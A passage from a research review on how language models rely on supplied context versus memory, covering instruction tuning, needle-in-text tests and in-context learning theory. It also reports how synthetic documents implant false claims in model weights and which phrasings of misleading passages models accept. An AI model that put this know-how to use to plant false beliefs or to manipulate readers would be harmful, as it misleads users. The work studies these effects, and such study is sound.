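| Early, unknown fact | 0.50 | 0.27 | +0.73 |
| Early, familiar fact | 0.50 | 0.88 | −0.06 |
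| Later, unknown fact | 0.99 | 0.72 | +0.01 |
| Later, familiar fact | 0.90 | 0.77 | −0.04 |

With equal numbers of both types, the net effect changes from positive to negative. The model also answers questions about familiar facts worse than before, because it now relies less on memory that had worked well for them.

The theorem concerns a test prompt whose context contradicts a remembered fact. If $M_t$ is the probability of the context's answer after $t$ training steps, divided by the combined probability of that answer and the remembered one, then

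$$M_1 > M_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_1 > M_2$$

The proof assumes that the model starts with equal attention on the context and the subject, that at least half the examples need their context, and that memory gives the stronger signal on the rest. If the context gave the stronger signal on those too, every example would push attention towards the context. The proof also assumes that training changes only the attention weights and uses the whole dataset at each step, and that the embeddings have a symmetry that simplifies the math.

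The theorem's most restrictive condition is the learning rate. The theorem establishes only that *some* learning rate produces the reversal, and the proof uses a first step so large that attention nearly saturates on the examples that need their context. The required step grows with the number of examples. If attention were a single number and the steps were tiny, attention would settle at a balance point and never turn back. The theorem therefore shows that a reversal is possible in this setting, but not that it occurs in ordinary training. The filtering experiments are better evidence about real models.

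Two further results cover cases the main theorem leaves out. Adding examples of pure recall, with no context, increases the push towards the subject. If training can also change the weights that determine what each token contributes, the model starts to store the answers to examples that initially needed their context, so the passages gradually become redundant.

### Remedies and their limits

Filtering out redundant examples works, but many instruction datasets don't mark where the context ends and the question begins, so a developer can't easily test how well a model does without the context. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried two other remedies.

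One attempted remedy was to add training questions whose passages contradict the model's memory. When the added data was about 10% of the size of Alpaca, the model relied on context notably more in the test with altered biographies, but not in the test with famous sayings. The added questions also lowered accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%, perhaps because they taught the model to avoid answers that agree with its memory. They made little difference with TULU, where they amounted to only 1%.

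The other approach was to train only the attention weights that determine which tokens the model attends to, not those that determine what information it takes from each token. This follows from the theory, since it limits how many new facts the model can store. It helped on the invented world events but not on the biographies or sayings, and it can lower benchmark scores.

A later experiment suggests that the decline is not inevitable. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on newer instruction data and tested it on questions from Goyal and colleagues. The model's accuracy stayed at around 80% to 90% throughout, with no marked rise and fall. As instruction tuning went on, however, its success depended more on whether the passage was short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. The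 experiment used one small model, and both the model and the data differed from those in the earlier experiments, so it's unclear which explains the different result.

### What the chat template does

After instruction tuning, a model can also become worse at using supplied text that doesn't conflict with anything it has memorized. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asked about it. One needle recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. They compared eight released instruction-tuned models, ranging from 7 to 27 billion weights, to the pretrained models they were tuned from.

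Most of the instruction-tuned models missed the needle more often than the pretrained models they were tuned from. Removing the chat template sharply reduced the errors, in some cases to below the pretrained model's level. So the tuned models could still find the needle, but they were less likely to do so when the template labelled the text as a user's.

In attention heads that normally retrieve text from the context, the template also shifted attention from the user's words to the assistant's. To test whether this shift affected performance, the researchers scaled down the attention on everything except the user's words in two Llama 2 models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, recall of the needle rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, still below the 95.8% it reached without the template. The same change slightly lowered scores on a test that requires arithmetic with facts from a passage. The shift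 in attention therefore explains at most part of the loss.

Wang and colleagues trace the bias to the training data, as Goyal and colleagues do, but they identify the examples differently. They take a model that has already had instruction tuning and measure how much attention it pays to the user's messages as it processes each response:

$$s(Y) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\;\max_h \sum_{x \in X} \text{Att}_h(y,x)$$

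Here $Y$ is the response, $X$ is everything the user has written so far, and $\text{Att}_h(y,x)$ is the attention from token $y$ to token $x$ in head $h$. An example counts as context-dependent if $s(Y)$ is above 0.6. By this standard, 10% of the instructions in the ShareGPT dataset are context-dependent, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. These shares depend on the choice of cutoff, and at 0.5 they rise to 14%, 22% and 34%. The score also counts attention to the user's question, so it only roughly measures dependence on a passage.

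Their remedy is to keep all the examples but add a special indicator token to each context-dependent request before training. Users can add the same token when they want the model to rely on the text they supply. The token helps the model distinguish the two kinds of response, so it no longer has to learn a single way of responding for both. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, which had the largest changes. The last two columns give ratings out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of general instruction following.

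| Training data | Needle recall, ordinary tuning | Needle recall, with indicator | MT-Bench, ordinary tuning | MT-Bench, with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 33.8% | 70.1% | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| WizardLM | 73.8% | 92.5% | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| UltraChat | 98.5% | 97.3% | 5.7 | 5.8 |

Across three models and three datasets, the indicator raised SQuAD scores modestly in all nine cases, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The large gains on the needle test came where ordinary tuning had scored poorly.

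The drop on MT-Bench after training on ShareGPT suggests that the indicator token has a drawback. The researchers included the token with every test question, even those with no passage to read. If only a few unusual training examples carry the token, a model may also associate it with their style. This explanation is consistent with ShareGPT having the smallest share of labelled examples.

### Faithfulness against instruction following

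Some researchers have seen a more general conflict between staying faithful to a text and answering open-ended requests well. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first trained LLaMA 7B to answer questions from passages and summarise articles, then trained it on general instruction data. After the second stage, GPT-4's rating of the model's instruction following rose from 0.30 to 0.74. On tasks that required answers or summaries in the model's own words, its faithfulness score, which estimates whether the supplied text supports the response, fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The score fell much less on tasks that required copying a phrase from a passage.

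Training in the reverse order had the opposite effect. Vicuna 7B, an instruction-tuned version of the same model, became more faithful after training on passages and articles, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. Response length accounts for some of the loss in each order, since models learn to give longer answers from general instruction data and shorter ones from reading tasks. Both losses remained when the researchers compared only responses of suitable length.

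However, to keep the two kinds of training separate, the researchers had removed from the instruction data any examples that came with a context. The model therefore stopped training on one skill while it learned the other, so the experiment does not show that the two skills are incompatible. The researchers' remedy suggests that a model can learn both. They trained a model on both kinds of data, sampled several responses to each of a set of requests, scored them for faithfulness, instruction following and accuracy, and trained the model further on the best. With 8,000 such examples, faithfulness rose by up to 18.8% compared with only mixing the data, while instruction following held steady.

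Newer work on later stages of training also suggests that models can recover lost reliance on context. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, started from instruction-tuned models and compared several kinds of further training. The most effective was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response in a pair over the other. In this case, the favoured response was the one that followed the passage. For a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, DPO raised the rate of following false passages from 58.6% to 96.4% on questions like those in its training data, but only from 55.8% to 64.6% on a different set of questions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to ordinary reading questions had almost no effect on the rate of following false passages.

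The training seems to have strengthened something the model already had. Before this training, Gupta and Gupta found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated cases where it followed the passage from cases where it followed memory. Subtracting that direction after training removed most of the gain from DPO.

As a side effect, scores on ordinary questions that require combining facts from several passages fell by 3 points in a larger Qwen model and by 9.5 in a Llama model, though they did not change in the smallest Qwen model. The experiments did not measure open-ended instruction following, so they don't show whether the trade-off Wu and colleagues reported still holds.

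### When following the passage is a mistake

All the conflict tests described here give credit for repeating a claim that contradicts the model's memory, but whether the model should repeat it depends on the case. A model that answers "Kabul" after reading that the capital has moved to Herat has ignored what might be news, while one that refuses to credit Fermi with the *Mona Lisa* has rejected a falsehood. The tests count both equally as failures to use the context.

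Suppose a passage and the model's memory disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the passage is right with probability $q$. A model that follows the passage at a fixed rate $r$ answers correctly with probability

$$qr + (1-q)(1-r)$$

Raising $r$ helps if $q$ is above one half and hurts if $q$ is below. A company whose model answers from the company's own up-to-date manuals probably wants $r$ close to 1. For a model that reads whatever a web search returns, $r$ needs to vary with the passage.

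Instruction tuning may already produce some variation of this kind. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained models with their released instruction-tuned versions. Each false fact was presented either as a single sentence or as a passage with supporting details. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer.

| Model | One sentence, pretrained | One sentence, instruction-tuned | Passage, pretrained | Passage, instruction-tuned |
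|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The instruction-tuned models resisted a bare assertion far more than the models they were tuned from, but adding a few invented details overcame most of that resistance. They would still accept a well-written falsehood and might not accept a true correction given in one short sentence.

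Instruction tuning may have weakened a tendency to repeat text rather than produced scepticism. The short prompts stated that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then began the same sentence again and stopped before the sport. A pretrained model might finish it with "basketball" merely because text often repeats itself. The researchers also left out the chat template. With passages, the use of context barely declined, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Goyal and colleagues, whose models came to rely less on context in passages of similar style. The released models had also undergone other kinds of training, which could explain the difference.

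Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) found the same general tendency in a broader comparison, *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, which gave 18 models with 1 to 30 billion weights false claims in 19 styles. Instruction-tuned models tended to accept the claims less than pretrained ones, and larger models less than smaller ones. Some of the variation between styles was sensible. Models were less likely to accept that London is the capital of France when the user reported it as a brother's belief, and more likely when the user cited an authority. But two styles that provide no evidence were also unusually persuasive: commands such as "remember that" and the tone people use with small children.

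Telling a model to follow its context can make it less accurate when that context contains both correct and misleading text. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models a misleading text together with a correct one. On questions they could answer from the correct text alone, the models were right 98.9% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 94.8% with a prompt that told them to follow the context. The second prompt also changed how readily they declined to answer, so greater reliance on the misleading text may explain only part of the drop.

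*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) criticises much of the research for trying only to make models rely more on context, and argues for methods that can steer a model towards either its context or its memory. Testing such methods would require some conflicts in which the passage is right and others in which the model's memory is right, with credit for the true answer in each case.

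## What the training data contributes

When two models trained with the same loss learn different things, the cause is probably the data. Slocum and colleagues kept the loss fixed and varied their false documents, and other researchers have done the same with data that can teach a model to use its context.

### How many false documents it takes

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents to see how much text it takes to teach a model a false claim. The models usually began to state the claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Beyond that, more documents mainly improved results on the egregious claims and on the test that compares descriptions of the true and false worlds.

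This fits the finding that a claim's initial probability predicts how well SDF implants it. Suppose training has to raise the probability of a claim to 0.9, which is log-odds of 2.2. If the claim starts at 0.3, its log-odds must rise by 3.0, from −0.8. If it starts at 0.001, they must rise by 9.1, from −6.9, which is about three times as far.

A larger set of documents also means more training steps, so the researchers ran a second experiment with a fixed number of steps, repeating smaller sets of documents. Far fewer documents worked just as well for the more plausible claims, but less well for the egregious ones. When they used 2,000 documents 20 times each instead of 40,000 once, a model endorsed the claim about code reviewers and "ignore" comments in 50% of its answers to open questions, down from 80%.

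The loss may also explain why making the documents consistent and direct helped more than making them realistic, though nobody has tested this explanation. If a fifth of the documents give some other temperature, the best probability to assign to "450" drops to 0.8. A vague document about "professional heat levels" may contain no token that becomes easier to predict once the model has learned the number. A leftover placeholder such as "[Name Here]" makes a document look fake but doesn't change the sentence about the oven.

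The format of the text matters as well as its directness. Plain expository text that asserted the claim implanted it less well than documents such as news articles or textbooks did, even with the same total number of tokens.

### Different wordings and different uses

Document variety mattered mostly for indirect questions. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many distinct prompts they used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the documents were just paraphrases of the description of the false world. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse when they had to apply the false claim in a task or reason about its consequences.

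The researchers conclude that varied documents force a model to integrate the claim into its existing knowledge. Varied documents may instead already contain more of the inferences, as Lampinen and colleagues' results with extra training text suggest.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared two ways of teaching facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. One repeated the same sentence in two formats, and the other used restatements, questions with answers, and implications of the fact. Models trained on the repeated sentence scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher on new questions under lenient scoring than under strict scoring. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that the models had stored facts they could not use flexibly. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

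In the paper's next experiment, training on 24 varied recall and paraphrase prompts, with no examples of the fact in use, still shrank the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4. So varied wording alone can close most of the gap, at least for questions about the fact. Paraphrases were not enough for the SDF experiments' indirect questions, which were further removed from the claim (an oven program, a bakery's maintenance budget).

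### Learning in context and learning in weights

Research on how training data leads a model to use its context began with labelling images, a simpler task than reading documents. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022), each training sequence contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters, then one more image for the model to label. A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the label, which researchers call in-weights learning, or find the character earlier in the sequence and copy its label.

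In some sequences, called "bursty", the character the model had to label appeared three times among the eight in the context. In the others, all eight were chosen at random. The researchers tested learning from context with new characters given arbitrary labels, and memory with familiar characters that did not appear in the context.

A higher proportion of bursty sequences made the models better at using context and worse at remembering. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, since each character then appeared less often. Neither property was enough by itself. The models also used context more when a character had several possible labels and kept the same one only within a sequence, which made memorised labels unreliable.

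As long as all characters were equally common, no model did both well. That changed when the frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution, in which the item of rank $x$ appears with probability

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

With an exponent of $\alpha = 1$, the most common character appears a thousand times as often as the thousandth most common. Models trained on this distribution memorised the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from context, but they never memorised the rare ones. Words in natural languages also have an exponent close to 1, so ordinary text may encourage both abilities. The architecture matters too, since recurrent networks, an older design without attention, never learned to use the context on the same sequences.

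### Why the use of context can fade

These runs lasted about 500,000 training steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, extended them to up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. The ability to learn from context appeared and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. This is surprising because every training context contained the answer, so the model never had to memorise anything. Using more characters slowed the decline, a moderate skew in their frequencies delayed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

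A partial explanation is that memory improves with repetition, while copying from an imperfect context does not. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, analyse a simplified model that uses whichever of the two predicts better for each input. With $C$ possible labels, after seeing an item $N$ times, a good memorising predictor has an excess loss of about

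$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log N}{N}$$

With ten labels, the loss from memory is 1.04 nats after the model has seen an item 10 times, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. Suppose the model copies by averaging over eight labels in the context, one of which is wrong. The loss from copying is then −log(7/8), or 0.13 nats, however long training lasts. The loss from memory therefore falls below the loss from copying after somewhat fewer than 200 sightings, and it never does so for an item that appears only a few times.

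The paper also reports that fine-tuning Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model, to memorise certain data could reduce its ability to learn from context. But the theory does not explain why the ability fades when copying would work perfectly, as in the experiments with only bursty sequences.

In-context learning may give way to a hybrid of memory and context use rather than to ordinary memory. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found such a hybrid in a two-layer network. After long training, the network gave the label it had memorised for a character if that label appeared anywhere in the context, even next to the wrong character. Without the label in the context, its accuracy was barely above chance. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the context, the network followed the context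 early in training and its memory later on.

A language model with such a habit would be easy to misjudge. It might answer "450°F" from a correct baking document and fail when the document is removed, which would look as if it reads well and has stored nothing. But it might also answer "450°F" when the document gives 350°F for cakes and mentions 450°F for pizza. The researchers made the original ability last in their small network by using the same image of a character in the context and in the question, instead of two different drawings of it.

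### Repetition, errors and rare facts

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, studied these questions using text closer to ordinary documents. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch, with the usual next-token loss, on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university and a field of study.

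A model trained on documents that stated each fact only once learned to recall the facts, but not to use information in its context about new people. In a second corpus, each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in random order, so the model could copy every fact from its context the second time it appeared. A model trained on this corpus learned to use its context first and to recall the facts later.

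The model trained on repeated facts also relied too much on its context. Without context, it gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.998, but when the prompt contained a false biography, it consistently repeated the false information.

A few errors in the training documents changed whether the model relied on its context or its memory. The researchers replaced 1% of the facts in the first of each document's two paragraphs with random ones and left the second paragraph correct. Early in training the model still preferred its context, but it switched to its memory as its recall improved. Copying from such documents is right at most about 99% of the time, and recalling well-learned facts is more accurate than that.

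The switch made the model bad at using the context to answer questions about people it had never seen. Its attention moved from the answer in the context to the person's name, as if to recall a fact it had never learned. Making some people much more common than others, with a Zipf exponent of 1, prevented most of this decline at the lowest error rate. The table gives the accuracy on unseen people at the end of training.

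| Error rate in the first paragraph | All people equally common | Skewed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

With skewed frequencies and 1% errors, the model relied on memory for the most common 5% of people and on context for the rarest 5%, which is roughly the desired behavior. With skew but no errors, it kept following the context even for people it had learned well. An exponent of 2 skewed the frequencies too much, and most people appeared too rarely for the model to learn them.

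Adding more people had a similar effect. With 100,000 or 200,000 people instead of 50,000, the model learned to read facts from its context but not to recall them from training. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. But if the number of training steps stayed the same, the model also saw each person less often, which could produce the same result.

Because the models were small and the texts artificial, the team also tested saved versions of the Pythia models from different points in pretraining. Early in pretraining, these models also tended to answer with a false capital city given in the prompt. Later they tended to answer from memory, most strongly in the largest models. This is only a correlation, since many other things change during pretraining.

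Kim and colleagues found that after instruction tuning on TULU, Pythia 6.9B and Olmo 7B followed the false context in most cases. The rate rose from 5% to 78% for Pythia and from 39% to 72% for Olmo. Goyal and colleagues, who also trained on TULU, found that reliance on context rose and then fell during tuning. Kim and colleagues used a different kind of prompt and measured only before and after tuning, so their results don't rule out a higher peak in between.

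Their last experiment is the most useful for separating the effect of the training data from the effect of the loss. They trained their own small models for another 500 steps on examples about 1,000 people, computing the loss only on the answers, as instruction tuning usually does. After training on examples without errors, a model that had relied on its memory relied more on context. After training on examples with errors, a model that had relied on context relied more on its memory, especially for facts it was confident about. The loss mask was the same in both cases, and the direction of the change depended on how reliable the context was.

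A developer who wants a model to use its context therefore has to consider whether the context in the training examples is accurate, as well as whether the responses need it. Wang and colleagues' share of context-dependent examples estimates how often responses draw on the user's text, but not how often that text is correct.

### Related and unrelated examples

A model can learn a bad habit even from accurate context if that context is always equally relevant. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on translation, database queries and semantic parsing (turning a sentence into a formal command). Each training example had up to five solved examples before the task, and the model had to predict only the final answer. The experiments differed in how the researchers chose the solved examples.

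When the researchers chose the examples in the fine-tuning prompts at random, the models learned the task but gained little from a closely related example at test time. Given such an example, they did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples in the prompt. When the researchers always chose the most similar examples, the models used related examples well, but they were usually weaker without them and somewhat more likely to copy.

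To measure blind copying, the team shuffled the answers in the prompt so that each was next to the wrong question. A model that uses the prompt carefully should output the answer next to the most similar question, while one that copies blindly might output any of them. Models trained on similar examples had the highest copying scores. No real prompt looks like this, so the test measures a tendency to copy more than how often models make mistakes in practice.

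Training on a mixture of prompts was among the best methods at every level of similarity in most of the tests. Some prompts had only random examples, some had only similar ones, and some had one similar example among random ones. The researchers also added a paraphrase of the question with its correct answer to some prompts. When only one example is similar, the model can lower its loss by working out which example is relevant, which training on only random or only similar examples doesn't require.

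Malu and colleagues did not use the same amount of compute for each method, and each model learned a single task with fairly short inputs. Their result may not carry over to a chatbot that has to judge a long web page.

### One claim or many, with the answer present or absent

SDF and instruction tuning on passages differ in two ways that have nothing to do with the loss. SDF repeats one claim across thousands of texts, while instruction data has a different answer in almost every example. And a model trained on passages can copy the answer, while the first mention in a false document has to come from the weights. Combining the two differences gives four kinds of training data:

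| | Answer absent from the context | Answer present in the context |
|---|---|---|
| **One claim in every example** | The model stores the claim. *Largely tested.* | The model repeats the claim, from memory, context or both. *Partly tested.* |
| **A different claim in each example** | The model stores little of each claim and gets no practice in reading. *Tested.* | The model learns to take answers from its context. *Tested.* |

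Uzunoglu and colleagues use the term "Information Abundance Paradox" for the shift from storing to copying between the left column and the right. "Abundance" here means abundance within a context, not the amount of training data. The two rows differ in how much of the data concerns a single claim.

A small extension of the earlier toy model of copying and storage gives rough numbers for all four cells. Let the log-odds of the correct answer be

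$$s_i = b + c\,x + m_i$$

where $x$ is 1 if a passage contains the answer and 0 if not, $c$ is the copying weight that all examples share, and $m_i$ stores claim $i$. Each cell gets 1,000 training steps, either on one claim or on 1,000 claims once each. Every answer starts at a probability of 0.01, and each step raises the active weights by 0.1 times the error.

| Training data | Trained claim, no passage | New claim, given in a passage |
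|---|---|---|
| One claim, answer absent | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| One claim, answer present | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 claims, answer absent | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 claims, answer present | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The first row resembles the usual description of SDF, and the last resembles that of instruction tuning on passages, although the loss is the same in both. A real pretrained model can already copy, so the numbers show only which way the data pushes it. The toy model also has no competition between memory and context, which can worsen a model's reading of its context, not just fail to improve it.

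SDF is the closest test of the first row, though not a pure one, because the model can copy the temperature after its first mention.

The third row resembles Lee and colleagues' training without passages and the first of Kim and colleagues' two corpora. The small model trained on that corpus did recall its facts, but it had seen each one many times. The fourth row has the most support, from Lee and colleagues' training with passages, Uzunoglu and colleagues' supporting documents, and the corpus with repeated facts.

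The second row is the least certain. If every passage and every answer gives 450°F, a model can fit the training data equally well by reading the passage or by always answering 450. In the closest experiment, Park and colleagues trained models with the news left in the conversation, and the models learned almost nothing they could use without it. The toy model predicts much more storage than that, but Park and colleagues trained on many news items rather than one and asked mainly about consequences. The chats with an instruction to pretend also belong in this row, but the instruction could have caused their results.

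None of these experiments covers all four cells. Lee and colleagues' test with false answers compares the two cells in the bottom row under the same mask, so it is the best evidence that having the answer in the context matters. The evidence for a difference between the top and bottom rows comes from comparing separate experiments, which used different models, claims and tests.

### What a clean test would hold equal

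A clean test would use one pool of false claims, say 1,000, with similar initial probabilities. The researchers would train some models on all the claims and others on one claim each, then compare them on the claims they share. Otherwise, a difference between the rows might only mean that one set of claims was easier to believe.

The examples without the answer should also include a filler passage, so that the number of tokens matches. But Uzunoglu and colleagues found that training on irrelevant documents makes a model more resistant to misleading ones. A version with no passage would show how much of the result comes from the filler.

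In all four cells, the loss should cover only the answer. Repeating the experiment with the loss on every token would then measure what masking adds. The answers should be short and state the claim once, so that the model can't copy it from its own earlier words.

The number of updates is harder to match, because conditions with different numbers of claims can't have both the same total and the same number per claim. If the model trained on one claim gets 1,000 updates, the test needs two versions of the condition with many claims, one with 1,000 updates in total and one with 1,000 per claim. If a model trained on the second version stores every claim as firmly as the model trained on one claim, then repetition rather than the variety of claims explains the difference between the rows.

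Finally, every model should get the same questions in the same format. Questions about the baking claim would come with no passage, with a passage that gives 450°F, with one that gives 375°F, and with one that gives 375°F for cakes and 450°F for pizza. A model that has learned to read the passage answers 375°F in the last two cases. A model that has stored the claim and ignores its context always answers 450°F, and one with the hybrid habit answers 450°F only when that number appears in the passage.
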